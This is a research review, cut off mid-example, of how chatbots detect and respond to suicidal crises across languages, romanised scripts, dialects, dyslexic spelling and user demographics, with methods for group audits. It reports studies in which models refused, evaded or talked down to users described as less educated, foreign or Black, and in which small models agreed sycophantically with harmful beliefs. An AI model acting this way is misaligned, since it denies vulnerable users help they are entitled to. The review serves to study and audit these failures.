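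Shivaprakash and colleagues conclude that current models can't meaningfully represent mood states in Indian languages. This conclusion is probably too strong. The software had no examples of the four moods to learn from, so it grouped the phrases by whatever differed most. With 11 languages in the set, that may have been language. Translating everything into English would remove this difference and make mood easier to distinguish. A fairer test would sort phrases within one language at a time or train a classifier on labelled examples. None of the phrases was about suicide. A chatbot that reads a whole conversation also has more information than an embedding of five words.

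### Mixed-language and romanised messages

In *Deep Learning Based Approach For Detecting Suicidal Ideation in Code-Mixed Hindi-English*, Agarwal and Dhingra (2021) describe what they believed was the first detector of suicidal thoughts for mixed Hindi and English. They found no suitable dataset, so they used software to convert 6,533 English Reddit posts into a mixture of the two languages. Of these, 3,098 came from a forum for people with suicidal thoughts, and the rest came from forums about topics such as jokes, history and cute animals. Their best model, IndicBERT, had an accuracy of 98.54%.

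This shows that a model can learn the task in principle, but the score is weak evidence of how well it would work on real messages. The model often only had to tell despair from a question about favourite plot twists, and there were no posts from people who were sad but not suicidal. The Hindi is also unnatural. One example ends with the carefully spelled "khud ko maarnaa caahtaa huun" ("want to kill myself"), whereas most people would type something like "marna chahta hu" in a chat.

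A more recent paper doesn't solve this problem. Majumder, Mimansa and Singh (2025), in *Detection of Suicidal Ideation in Code-Mixed Hindi-English Social Media Text*, describe their dataset as new, but it is probably closely related to the 2021 one, since it also has 6,533 samples from Reddit and also uses software to mix the languages. IndicBERT had a sensitivity of 89%. A version of BERT made for English did slightly better overall, with an accuracy of 88.2%, which may mean that the mixed text still contained plenty of English clues.

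The best evidence on real romanised messages comes from maternity care. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) studied questions that pregnant women, mothers and caregivers had sent to an Indian health charity on WhatsApp. More than four in five of the Hindi messages were in Latin letters, so a test that used only Hindi script would have left out most of the charity's Hindi-speaking users.

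Human annotators labelled each of 3,153 messages in English, Nepali and five Indian languages as an emergency, not an emergency or too vague to tell. Language models then did the same. The table shows the average for the four best models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Correct label | Model's label | English | Native script | Romanised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Emergency | 68.1% | 66.8% | 65.4% |
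| Emergency | Not an emergency | 16.1% | 21.2% | 15.3% |
| Emergency | Too vague to tell | 15.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Not an emergency | Emergency | 2.5% | 3.8% | 7.4% |
| Not an emergency | Too vague to tell | 20.2% | 12.8% | 25.2% |

The models recognised about two-thirds of emergencies however people wrote them. With romanised text, they were less likely to dismiss an emergency and more likely to call it vague, and they raised about twice as many false alarms as with native script. A chatbot could still catch an emergency it considers vague by asking a question such as "Are you safe right now?", but a classifier that can only flag or ignore messages may well ignore it.

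To check that the spelling was responsible, Khullar and colleagues had GPT-4o translate 453 English health questions into both scripts of each language. Although the two versions had the same meaning, the models still scored an average of 5.4 points lower on the romanised one. In a test of one model, Qwen3-32B, labels also changed more often for romanised messages when the researchers varied the model's randomness setting. Two people who send the same romanised message could therefore get different responses.

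The cause of the errors varied by language. Another model analysed the reasoning Qwen3-32B generated before each wrong label on the charity's romanised messages. In Hindi, Qwen had interpreted the message correctly in 73% of these cases but still assigned the wrong label. In Telugu, which has less training data, it had failed to interpret the message correctly in 74% of cases. A crisis classifier could likewise translate a romanised Hindi message such as "kisi ko farak nahi padega" ("it won't matter to anyone") correctly and still score it below the threshold.

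## Refusals and quality of replies by user group

Two people can describe the same crisis to a chatbot, and it can recognise the risk in both messages, yet one of them may still get a worse reply. The reply can fail in several ways, shown here with invented examples:

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| No referral | Sympathy and a tip about sleep, with no mention of a helpline |
| Refusal | "I can't help with that", and nothing more |
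| Condescension | An explanation in baby talk, or a joke about the user's spelling |
| Worse advice | "See how you feel next week", to someone who needs help tonight |
| Unusable referral | An English-only phone line, for someone who speaks Bengali |

Nobody seems to have compared how models reply to crisis messages written in different ways. In tests on other subjects, one older model often refused or talked down to users who seemed both foreign and uneducated. Large models now rarely refuse everyday questions, but they still give slightly less complete answers to people who write simply.

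### Users described as less educated or foreign

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) report the fullest test of refusals and condescension in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*. They gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the much smaller Llama 3 8B a short first-person biography of the user, followed by a multiple-choice question. They used 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and 817 from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Each model also answered every question without a biography, as a control.

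GPT-4 wrote most of the biographies. The researchers asked it to describe someone "very educated" or "very uneducated", and for some they added that the person "speaks poor English". To compare countries, they also adapted real biographies of PhD students, changing the names and places.

One experiment used biographies with matching hobbies and interests, so that mainly education and country differed. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

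| Biography | GPT-4, science | GPT-4, misconceptions | Claude, science | Claude, misconceptions | Llama, science | Llama, misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 81.0 | 95.6 | 78.2 | 88.7 | 44.1 |
| American, highly educated | 95.4 | 79.9 | 94.1 | 76.5 | 67.4 | 48.5 |
| Iranian, highly educated | 96.0 | 80.4 | 94.8 | 77.4 | 77.0 | 48.4 |
| American, less educated | 96.2 | 79.1 | 91.7 | 74.1 | 74.3 | 45.7 |
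| Iranian, less educated | 95.4 | 80.2 | 69.3 | 66.2 | 66.0 | 50.1 |

Claude's score on the science questions fell by 26 points for the less educated Iranian user, but by only 4 for the less educated American and less than 1 for the highly educated Iranian. The two traits together lowered the score far more than either did alone. GPT-4's score barely changed.

Llama's results are harder to interpret. Its science score fell with every biography here, including the highly educated American's, which lowered it by 21 points. It scored about 89% to 91% with the adapted PhD biographies, so the wording of the biographies may have affected its score more than the user's education did.

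All three models scored lower on the misconception questions when the user's biography described a non-native English speaker. On the science questions, the evidence of a drop was weaker for Claude and Llama, and GPT-4 showed no clear drop. Among highly educated users, country alone made little difference to how GPT-4 and Llama performed, but Claude did worse for Iranian users, though not for Chinese users.

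Claude declined to choose an answer for 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.0% for less educated Americans and 3.6% when there was no user biography. GPT-4 and Llama refused most often when there was no biography.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues then read the refusals and found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's responses to less educated users, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users. The 43.74% seems to be a share of refusals, not of all answers. If it also holds for less educated foreign users, Claude used such language in response to about one in twenty of their questions (43.74% of the 10.9% it refused).

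Some of these replies imitated broken English, and others were polite but insulting. In one example from Poole-Dayan and colleagues' 2024 preprint, Claude declined to answer a question because "it seems outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". It had answered the same question correctly for other users.

Claude also refused to answer less educated users from Iran or Russia on certain topics, including drugs, weapons and women's health. This matters for crisis support because people at risk often mention pills or a gun. If a chatbot refuses as soon as either comes up, the conversation may end before the user gets any help.

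The study is limited by its use of 2024 models and a science quiz, which is very different from a plea for help. Models tend to caricature people when they write biographies, which may have exaggerated the effects. The traits came mostly from the biography, while the question stayed in standard English, so the results don't show how a model treats someone who simply misspells words. Few people introduce themselves to a chatbot this way, but ChatGPT's memory feature stores personal details across conversations, which could have a similar effect.

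### Newer models refuse less but leave things out

The closest thing to a replication on 2026 models is *MIRA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). *MIRA* uses many versions of 60 low-risk health questions, on subjects such as vaccines and osteoporosis. Some versions use medical terms and are well organised, while others ask for the same information in the less technical, less structured wording typical of people with low health literacy, who find health information hard to use. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 4,320 prompts in English and Chinese.

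Refusals had practically disappeared. Every model's average score for avoiding the question was between 1.000 and 1.002, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5. Two medically trained reviewers checked 230 answers and found no factual errors.

But answers to questions in low-literacy wording left out more. Their average score for missing content was 0.12 points worse on the five-point scale, and the difference was in the same direction for all five models. These answers also contained slightly fewer concrete next steps.

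This effect is small. The gap between the best model (DeepSeek V4 Pro) and the worst (Llama 3.3 70B) was 0.79 points, nearly seven times as large, so a user's choice of chatbot mattered more than their wording. Some of the effect may have come from the clearer context in the high-literacy versions of the questions.

In a crisis, the missing content could include important advice, such as when to call an ambulance or what to do if the helpline is busy. But the test excluded self-harm and acute crises, which companies specifically train their models to handle. A model that shortens an answer about osteoporosis may still give everyone the same crisis advice.

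*Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) also reports no refusals by GPT-4 or a LLaMA model for any of eight identity groups, although the tone of the replies varied. The prompts were non-sensitive requests, such as career advice, and each group had only 30. A model that refused 3% of the time would still have a 40% chance of answering all 30 (0.97³⁰).

Small models may still react to who the user claims to be. Haq and Saldías's study partly followed up Poole-Dayan and colleagues' work. When the user said he was Black, Gemma 3 12B evaded the task 630 times in about 2,200 attempts, compared with 95 times when the user gave no identity. Across all conditions, only 38 of its 1,743 failures were outright refusals, and the rest were evasions. A company that counts only phrases like "I can't help with that" could therefore miss most of the replies that leave a user without help.

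Poorly written requests can also lead to poorly written replies. Zhou and colleagues tested models on simulated learner English and found that they didn't copy spelling or grammar mistakes. But when a request was badly organised or had a limited vocabulary, the reply tended to have the same weakness. Simpler vocabulary may help someone who reads slowly, but poor organisation doesn't help any reader. The tests covered only the first reply. Users can ask again, though someone in crisis may not have the energy to.

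### Typos, tone and medical advice

Changes in spelling and tone can also affect whether a model's reply includes advice to seek care. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) took 208 patient questions, 61 about cancer and 147 from a Reddit forum, and altered how each was written while trying to keep the medical facts the same. GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and Palmyra-Med, a medical model, then answered the originals and the altered versions.

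Llama 3 8B, the smaller of the two Llama models, also read every answer, including its own, and recorded three yes-or-no decisions: whether the patient should manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or get a test or other resource. Models sometimes change their advice even when the message stays the same, so the researchers measured this background rate and subtracted it. The table shows the remaining rate, in percentage points, for the decision about managing at home.

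| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed to "manage at home" | Wrongly changed to "manage at home" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic, colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

The last column uses clinicians' answers as the standard, which were available for only 60% to 80% of the questions.

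Typos made the advice less consistent, but the evidence that they led to less care is mixed. Wrong advice to manage at home became slightly more common, but wrong advice not to see a clinician did not increase significantly. A program inserted the typos, so they may not resemble dyslexic spelling.

Writing everything in lower case had a clearer effect, even though it can't have changed the medical facts. This is surprising because so many people type that way.

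Colourful language had the largest effect, and people in distress often write emotionally. If the same thing happened in a crisis conversation, the person who sounded most desperate could get the least urgent advice. The result for colourful language is less certain, though, because Llama 3 8B rewrote the messages to be more dramatic. The rewritten messages were 10% to 15% longer, so the model may have changed some medically important details.

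Gourabathina and colleagues also tested diagnosis in simulated conversations, using 1,333 cases. Typos lowered accuracy by 6.5 to 7.5 points, depending on the format, but swapping the patient's gender or putting the text in capitals lowered it by about as much. The models seem to have been sensitive to almost any change.

These are also older models. Human clinicians may react to a patient's style too, and *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) presents data for comparing them with models. Even so, the experiment is a useful warning for anyone testing crisis replies, because a chatbot can recognise what a misspelled or emotional message is about and still underestimate how urgent it is.

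### Agreement and warmth in different languages

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong or the idea is harmful. It can be dangerous when the user believes that their family would be better off without them. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in 38 languages with six small and medium-sized open-weight models.

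For each prompt, the researchers prepared one reply that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or declined, rather than having the models write replies. They calculated the probability each model assigned to each reply, averaging the log-probability over its tokens so that longer replies weren't at a disadvantage. They counted a result as sycophancy if the agreeing reply scored higher. The table shows how often that happened.

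| Model | 19 languages with much training data | 14 with less | 5 with almost none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

The middle group includes Hindi, Tamil and Urdu, and the last group includes Khmer, Lao and Burmese. Sarvam-M, which its developers trained for Indian languages, did as well in the middle group as in the first. This suggests that the right training can close the gap, even in a fairly small model.

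The gap between the first and last groups was no smaller on dangerous topics than on neutral ones. For Qwen, it was 19.8 points on topics such as illegal activities and drug use, and 18.2 points on neutral topics.

Some of what Shah and colleagues describe as a collapse in safety may be models not understanding the language. A model that couldn't read Khmer and chose at random would pick the agreeing reply about half the time, and several scores in the last column are close to that. On the most dangerous topics, some models scored above 70% in languages like Khmer and Lao. That is harder to explain by guessing, although the wording of the prepared replies could have influenced it.

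Either explanation would be bad for someone in distress. If they write in Khmer that calling a helpline is pointless, a small model may not reliably choose the reply that gently disagrees. The study didn't test the largest chatbots, and choosing between two prepared replies differs from holding a conversation.

The general quality of replies also varies by language. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) reports that an AI judge consistently rated replies in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew below those in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. The judge might have preferred English, so the researchers translated some replies and had it rate them again. English replies translated into Hindi still scored higher than Hindi replies translated into English, so the difference was probably in the content of the replies.

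The evidence on one large chatbot's manner is better. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, covers 309,815 real conversations in the 20 most used languages on Claude.ai, split equally among Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A version of Claude recorded which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, appeared in each conversation. Statistical software then reduced these values to four scales, based on which ones tended to occur together, including warmth versus rigour and deference versus caution. The analysis adjusted for the user's task, topic and values.

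Claude's replies were warmest in Hindi and Arabic, with more humour, politeness and praise. They were most rigorous in English and Russian, where Claude more often questioned assumptions and asked for evidence. Replies were most deferential and briefest in Arabic, and most cautious in English.

A warm reply may encourage someone in distress to keep talking, while a demand for evidence could feel like an accusation. But deference can be risky if it means accepting a person's belief that nothing will help. An Arabic speaker might therefore get a kinder reply than an English speaker, but one less likely to challenge their hopelessness or warn of danger. A Hindi speaker who writes in English might also get a less warm reply than Claude would give in Hindi.

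These are only possibilities, because the study covered ordinary requests for advice or judgement and Anthropic didn't measure how the differences affected users. The deference versus caution scale, probably the most important for safety, was one of the two that varied least between languages.

The four scales together explain only about 15% of the variation between conversations. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* also notes that a Claude model judged Claude's replies. Anthropic checked its labels on 800 conversations translated into eight languages but couldn't rule out remaining bias.

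### Referrals that people can use

A correct referral can still be useless if the person can't understand the helpline's staff. Anthropic selects the helplines in its banner by the user's location. According to its help page, many services in the directory offer support in local languages, but these may not include the user's language. A Bengali speaker in Italy could write to Claude in Bengali, get a good reply in Bengali and reach a helpline that answers only in Italian. The page doesn't mention matching helplines to the language of the conversation.

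The wording around the number matters too. One common measure of how easy a text is to read, which Zhou and colleagues used in their study, is the Flesch Reading Ease score:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Most texts score between 0 and 100, and higher is easier. Here are two invented referrals:

| Referral | Words per sentence | Syllables per word | Score |
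|---|---|---|---|
| "If you are experiencing suicidal ideation, please consider contacting a qualified mental health professional or a crisis helpline immediately." | 19 | 2.37 | −13 |
| "You can call or text this number now. It is free. A person will answer." | 5 | 1.20 | 100 |

The first referral sounds professional, but it is so hard to read that it scores below the bottom of the scale. The formula is crude because it measures only length, not whether a word is familiar or whether the advice makes sense. It also works only for English. Still, it would flag a referral like the first one as too hard to read.

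Length is a separate problem because even easy sentences take time to read. At 100 words a minute, a typical 320-word reply in DistressBench would take more than three minutes to read, and the top model's 747 words would take about seven and a half.

A reply can be plain and complete. Xu and colleagues marked answers down for missing content, not for simple language. A person with low literacy needs the same information as anyone else, in easier words and with the most urgent part first.

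People also differ in how they can contact a helpline. A dyslexic person may find it much easier to call than to type. Someone with limited English may prefer text, which gives them time to look up words, and others find phone calls frightening in any language. Anthropic says that many helplines offer text and online chat as well as calls, and in the United States people can call or text 988. But the only local service in a user's language may be a phone line.

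The digital safety plan that Anthropic links to involves no phone calls. It takes about five minutes and goes one step at a time, which should suit people who find long pages difficult. But it still requires some reading and writing, and Anthropic says it is no substitute for crisis support.

People who avoid both reading and phoning have the fewest options. ChatGPT's trusted contact feature could help some of them, because a friend or relative gets the alert and can come in person. But the user has to find the feature and set it up before the crisis, which involves reading.

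## Test messages and crisis labels

To test whether crisis detection works for dyslexic users, a company needs messages that resemble what dyslexic people write, each with a reliable label for whether the writer is in crisis. The most realistic messages are private, and the easiest ones to produce may not resemble anyone's writing. Reliable labels are also hard to get, because people have to assign them and even experienced clinicians disagree about who is at risk.

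The best approach is probably to pay members of each group to write test messages, and to prepare a standard English version of each. Clinicians and people who know how each group writes can then label the messages together. A smaller set of real conversations, used with consent, would help show whether the test messages are realistic. None of the crisis tests described so far does all of this.

### Where messages can come from

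| Source | What it controls | What it distorts |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that rewrite standard messages | The meaning, and the number and type of changes | Real errors and dialects are less regular than the rules |
| A language model imitating the group | The topic, the level of risk and how openly the user speaks, if the model follows instructions | The wording reflects the model's idea of the group |
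| Members of the group, writing on request | The situation and the intended meaning, which the writer can confirm | Writers are calmer and may take more care than usual |
| Real conversations, with consent | Very little, but the wording and distress are genuine | People who agree to share may differ from those who refuse |

Rewriting test messages with fixed rules gives the cleanest comparison. If a classifier flags "better off without me" but not "beter of without me", the spelling must be the cause. Rules based on dyslexia research, like those Price and Wu used, produce errors that are more realistic than random typos.

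Simple rules for converting test messages into a dialect can produce sentences that no speaker would write. A rule that changes "am" to "be" would turn "I am scared right now" into "I be scared right now". This is wrong in African American English (AAE), where "be" marks a habitual action or state. If a classifier missed that message, the result would be weak evidence of how it treats AAE speakers.

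### Language models as test users

Persona-based localisation is an easy way to imitate several groups. A developer describes a simulated patient in English, then changes only the nationality and language. Xu and Abdullah created the simulated patients in their depression interviews this way.

Xu and Abdullah conclude from the judges' lower accuracy outside English that changing the nationality and language isn't enough to create valid patients. But the kinds of errors depended heavily on which model was judging. The table shows how many serious errors four of the judges made. An error is serious if the judge chose the wrong patient when the two were in different severity bands. The counts follow from the published percentages, and each is out of at most 66 pairs.

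| Judge | English | Mandarin | Hindi | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 5 | 12 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0 | 2 | 13 | 17 |

The first two judges made at most three serious errors in any language, so the simulated patients seem to have kept most of the differences in severity.

The interviews may still be unrealistic, because no clinician or native speaker checked them. A model could express severe depression in Bengali using phrases that Bengali speakers would never choose. If those phrases were translated English idioms, they might be easier to classify than real messages, and an audit would underestimate the gap between languages.

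VERA-MH is an open-source chatbot safety test from the mental-health company Spring Health. One language model plays a user who may be suicidal, and a second grades the chatbot's behaviour. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) compared the second model's grades with those of clinicians. The study combined 10 user profiles, three models playing the user and three chatbots to produce 90 conversations. Three clinicians graded each conversation.

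The AI judge agreed with the clinicians' majority view (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81) about as well as the clinicians agreed with each other (0.77). On this measure, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the four models tested as judges missed 15% to 23% of the behaviour that most clinicians considered potentially very harmful. Agreement also seemed weaker when users were at lower risk or disclosed less, though the samples were small. If so, the judge is least reliable on indirect messages, where dialect and spelling probably matter most.

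VERA-MH's simulated users probably all write in standard English. Their profiles vary in age, gender, race or ethnicity, symptoms, suicide risk and openness, but Bentley and colleagues mention no variation in spelling, dialect or first language. They list systematically varied wording as future work.

The simulated users didn't always follow their instructions. Clinicians' ratings of how openly a user spoke matched the profile only 36.5% of the time. Their ratings of suicide risk matched 71.6% of the time, and most of the ratings that didn't match were lower than intended. Clinicians also rated the realism of the users' communication style at 2.9 out of 5 on average. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that a model will write convincing AAE or dyslexic English just because it is instructed to. The prompts are public, so researchers could add such users and ask people who write that way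 to check the results.

Varied patient profiles can also make a test seem to cover more kinds of writing than it does. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026), Areias, Botelho and colleagues tested a Sword Health safety system on 662 simulated conversations. Of the 200 patient profiles, 40% had a minority racial background and 64.5% had no college degree. But a language model wrote all the patients' messages, so these percentages don't show that the writing varied in the same way.

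### Writing by members of the group

Commissioned messages can contain errors and expressions that neither a rule nor a model would produce. The researcher might describe a situation and ask the participant to write what they would type to a chatbot, with autocorrect on or off as they normally have it. An editor would then prepare the standard version, whereas researchers usually start with standard text and alter it. The editor should check the meaning with the writer, because only the writer can be sure whether "now" in "i am now safe" was meant to be "not".

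*Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* based its test cases on participants' own experiences of suicidal thoughts, partner violence and substance misuse, and the participants rated the severity themselves. Suicide risk was harder for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet to assess than the other two problems. Researchers could use the same method for a group audit, but they would also have to keep the participants' own spelling and phrasing, which can disappear when someone else writes up the case.

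Writing about suicide can be distressing, so participants should be able to use an invented situation, stop at any time and get support. Bentley and colleagues offered mental-health support even to clinicians who only read simulated conversations.

Participants should also write more than one message. *Expert-Level Crisis Detection in Mental Health Conversations* (Byun, Lott and colleagues, 2026) found that models are much worse at detecting crises in conversations than in single texts. An audit of single messages alone could therefore make a system look better than it is.

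### Real conversations

Crisis services have the most realistic messages. *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* used 100 transcripts from krisenchat, a German text-based crisis service for people up to age 25. But people who contact a crisis service have already decided to ask for help, so they may be more direct than someone who mentions despair while asking a chatbot about something else.

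Real conversations are also hard to share. *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk* tested models on text-based crisis counselling conversations. The researchers cannot publish these conversations for privacy reasons, so other teams can't simply download them and check whether the models work equally well for dyslexic or second-language writers.

A company can ask its users for consent to share their messages, but people who find reading difficult, whose messages it most needs, may refuse a two-page form that they can't follow. A short explanation in plain words, with an audio version and translations, would reduce this problem. The company should ask before or well after a crisis, because a person in acute distress can't easily weigh up the request.

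### Deciding who belongs to a group

The most direct method is to ask the participants who write test messages whether they are dyslexic, which language they learned first and which dialect they speak. Self-reports are incomplete because many dyslexic adults have never been diagnosed and some people are ashamed of poor literacy. A question such as "Do you often find spelling difficult?" may get more complete answers than one about diagnosis.

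Researchers can also infer group membership from text or location. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, used both to find tweets in AAE. They took 59.2 million tweets from 2013 that had map coordinates and looked up the racial composition of the census area around each one, which typically had 600 to 3,000 residents. A statistical model learned which words were associated with which kind of area. It scored each message on its wording as well as its author's usual locations, so a tweet in standard English from a mostly Black neighbourhood could get a low AAE score.

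The researchers kept about 830,000 tweets from users with a score of at least 80%. Known features of AAE were much more common in these tweets than in tweets associated with White areas. The habitual "be" before a verb, for example, appeared about 12 times as often.

The method was much less reliable for other groups. In an early version with only two categories, Spanish words ended up in the African American one. When the researchers added Hispanic and Asian categories, the Spanish words moved to the Asian category, along with words from other foreign languages. A similar model would be a poor way to find second-language writers.

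Even for AAE, Blodgett and colleagues call their location data a rough proxy and note that many speakers don't fit it. The 80% cut-off also skews the sample towards people who use a lot of dialect. Such strong dialect was rare in the Crisis Text Line conversations that Gong and colleagues studied, so a test built from these tweets could overestimate how often dialect causes a missed crisis.

Inferring dyslexia is even riskier. Rose and Chakraborty report 93% accuracy, but their data came from 921 spelling errors by only 21 British university students. Accuracy fell to 82% without three features that describe the writer's whole essay, such as how many errors it contained. The model also needs the correct spelling of each misspelled word, which a chatbot company would have to guess.

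The model correctly classified 94% of dyslexic errors and 91% of other errors. If one chatbot user in ten were dyslexic, only about 54% of the users it labelled dyslexic would actually be dyslexic, even if it classified users as accurately as it classified errors. Rose and Chakraborty also warn that a model trained mostly on one dialect may mistake the spellings of another for signs of dyslexia.

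The third method is to look only at the form of the message. An audit could compare messages in which more than 10% of the words are misspelled with messages that have no errors, without deciding who wrote them. This can show whether a detector misses misspelled messages more often, but not whether it misses dyslexic users' messages more often.

For a company checking real conversations, the narrower question is often better because it intrudes less on users' privacy. A record that someone has talked about suicide is already sensitive. Adding a guess about their dyslexia, race or migration history could cause further harm if the record leaked or reached an employer, an insurer or the immigration authorities. Rose and Chakraborty describe similar dangers in schools, where a label can follow a student for years. A wrong guess can do as much damage as a right one, and users can't correct it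 if they don't know it was made.

A company can avoid most of this by asking volunteers about their background and monitoring everyone else only by how their messages are written. It can count flagged and unflagged messages by type of writing and keep only the totals, so that no user's record contains a guess about who they are.

### How far clinicians agree

*Suicide- and crisis-risk detection using large language models in mental-health chatbots* (Weber, Klebe and colleagues, 2026) used 200 segments of real conversations from a mental-health chatbot. Five clinical experts independently labelled each segment for suicide or crisis risk, and they often disagreed. The researchers then gave one language model five sets of instructions, each telling it to flag risk more readily than the last. The model's miss rate, measured against the experts' consensus, fell from 87% to 0%, while false alarms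 rose.

The model erred mostly on segments that the clinicians had also disagreed about. Weber and colleagues conclude that these errors mainly reflect uncertainty that nobody can remove, which is plausible when a message is vague. But anyone auditing performance by user group also has to consider whether the clinicians and the model both struggled with unfamiliar wording. If they did, someone who knows the dialect or is used to the spelling could settle some of the disagreements.

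Clinicians agree more about whether a conversation shows risk than about where the risk appears. Agreement among the five psychologists in the study by Areias and colleagues was 0.79 (alpha) for whole conversations but only 0.60 for individual messages. When they disagreed about where the risk began, their answers were about two turns apart on average. Labels for whole conversations are therefore more reliable, but a company also needs to know whether its system reacts in time.

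Researchers also have to turn several opinions into one label. Areias and colleagues counted a conversation as risky if even one psychologist flagged it. This rule is cautious, but it makes a conversation more likely to be labeled risky when more people read it. Suppose each psychologist independently has a 20% chance of flagging a borderline conversation. With three readers, the chance of at least one flag is 49% (1 − 0.8³), and with five it is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). All five psychologists read the conversations for 60 of the profiles, and three read each of the others. An audit should use the same number of readers for every group, because otherwise the labels could differ between groups even if the actual risk doesn't.

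Judging a chatbot's reply can be harder than judging the user's message. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 replies on eight qualities, such as empathy and potential for harm. Agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where researchers usually want at least 0.40, and it was lowest for replies about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, one psychiatrist put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture. If one gives a reply 1 out of 5 and another gives it 5, the average of 3 represents neither view, so it is better to keep the separate ratings.

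The clinicians who tested VERA-MH agreed much more closely, perhaps because they all worked for one company and trained together on a detailed scoring guide. Training can remove real confusion, but it can also lead everyone to make the same mistakes. If none of the clinicians knows AAE, they may all give a message written in it the same wrong label.

AI judges also disagree about what counts as a crisis. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 checked 3,000 items for signs of a crisis. All three gave the same answer on 93.2% of the items, but most of those were items that none of them flagged. The published totals imply that they disagreed on about 40% of the items flagged by at least one judge. Claude flagged about 50% more items than GPT-5, so the number of crises in a test can depend heavily on which model labels it.

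### How a misread message hides a miss

Labelling mistakes matter most when labellers and the classifier misread the same messages. Suppose AAE speakers write 100 real crisis messages and the classifier flags 70 of them, so its true sensitivity is 70%. Labellers who don't know the dialect wrongly mark 20 of the 100 as harmless. The table compares two ways this could happen.

| | Correct labels | 20 wrong labels, spread at random | 20 wrong labels, all on messages the classifier missed |
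|---|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled as a crisis | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Of these, flagged by the classifier | 70 | 56 | 70 |
| Measured sensitivity | 70% | 70% | 87.5% |

If labellers miss crisis messages at random, the measured sensitivity stays the same, although 14 correct flags are counted as false alarms. A poor classifier looks good if the labellers miss the same messages it does. If its sensitivity for standard English is 90%, a real sensitivity gap of 20 points appears to be only 2.5 points.

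If similar people labelled the test messages and the classifier's training data, the test labels and the classifier are likely to share mistakes. These shared mistakes can also hide false alarms. For example, if a labeller and the classifier both take a joke in dialect for a threat of suicide, the test counts it as a correct detection.

Telling labellers which dialect they are reading can help, as Sap and colleagues found with offensive language, but it doesn't teach them what an unfamiliar phrase means. A better method is to have a speaker of the dialect explain the message in plain words, including whether it sounds serious, joking or routine. A clinician then reads both the message and the explanation and judges the risk. Ideally, some labellers would know both the dialect and how to assess risk. Someone who texts in romanised Hindi should explain messages written that way, and someone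 used to reading dyslexic spelling should explain messages that contain it. None of the labellers should see the classifier's score beforehand.

Paired messages make labelling easier. Clinicians can label the standard version, and people who know the group's writing can check that the original means the same thing. Both versions then get the same label, so a missed crisis won't go uncounted because a clinician misread the spelling or dialect. Real conversations have no standard version, so they need the fuller procedure. Recording how often labellers disagree about each group's messages is also useful. If they disagree more about AAE than about standard English, and the difference shrinks when AAE speakers join the panel, the original labellers probably misunderstood some of the messages.

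## Measuring differences between groups

A group audit tests one crisis-detection system on messages from several groups of writers and compares its error rates between them. Miss rates are usually the most important to compare, because a missed crisis can leave someone without help. A company can realistically collect about 200 crisis messages per group, which is enough to detect a 10-point difference in miss rates. Detecting smaller differences requires far more messages, as does auditing real conversations, where crises are rare.

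### Steps of an audit

1. Choose one version of the system, with the threshold and instructions that users get. Decide what counts as a detection: a banner, a helpline number in the reply, or either.
2. Choose the groups, the error that matters most and the smallest difference worth finding. Write these down before looking at any results, because anyone who compares enough groups in enough ways will find a large gap somewhere.
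3. Collect labelled crisis and non-crisis messages from each group, ideally with a standard English version of each.
4. Run every message more than once, since many models give different answers to the same text.
5. Calculate each group's miss rate and false-positive rate, with an interval that shows the uncertainty.
6. Check whether the gap between groups is larger than chance would produce.
7. Read the missed messages, and count direct statements and hints separately.
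8. Publish every group's rates and sample sizes, and repeat the audit when the model or threshold changes.

### An example with 200 messages per group

Suppose a company tests a classifier on 200 crisis messages in standard English and 200 by dyslexic writers. The classifier misses 20 of the standard messages and 40 of the dyslexic ones. A different 200 messages would give slightly different results, so each miss rate needs a margin of error. The Wilson interval works well for percentages like these:

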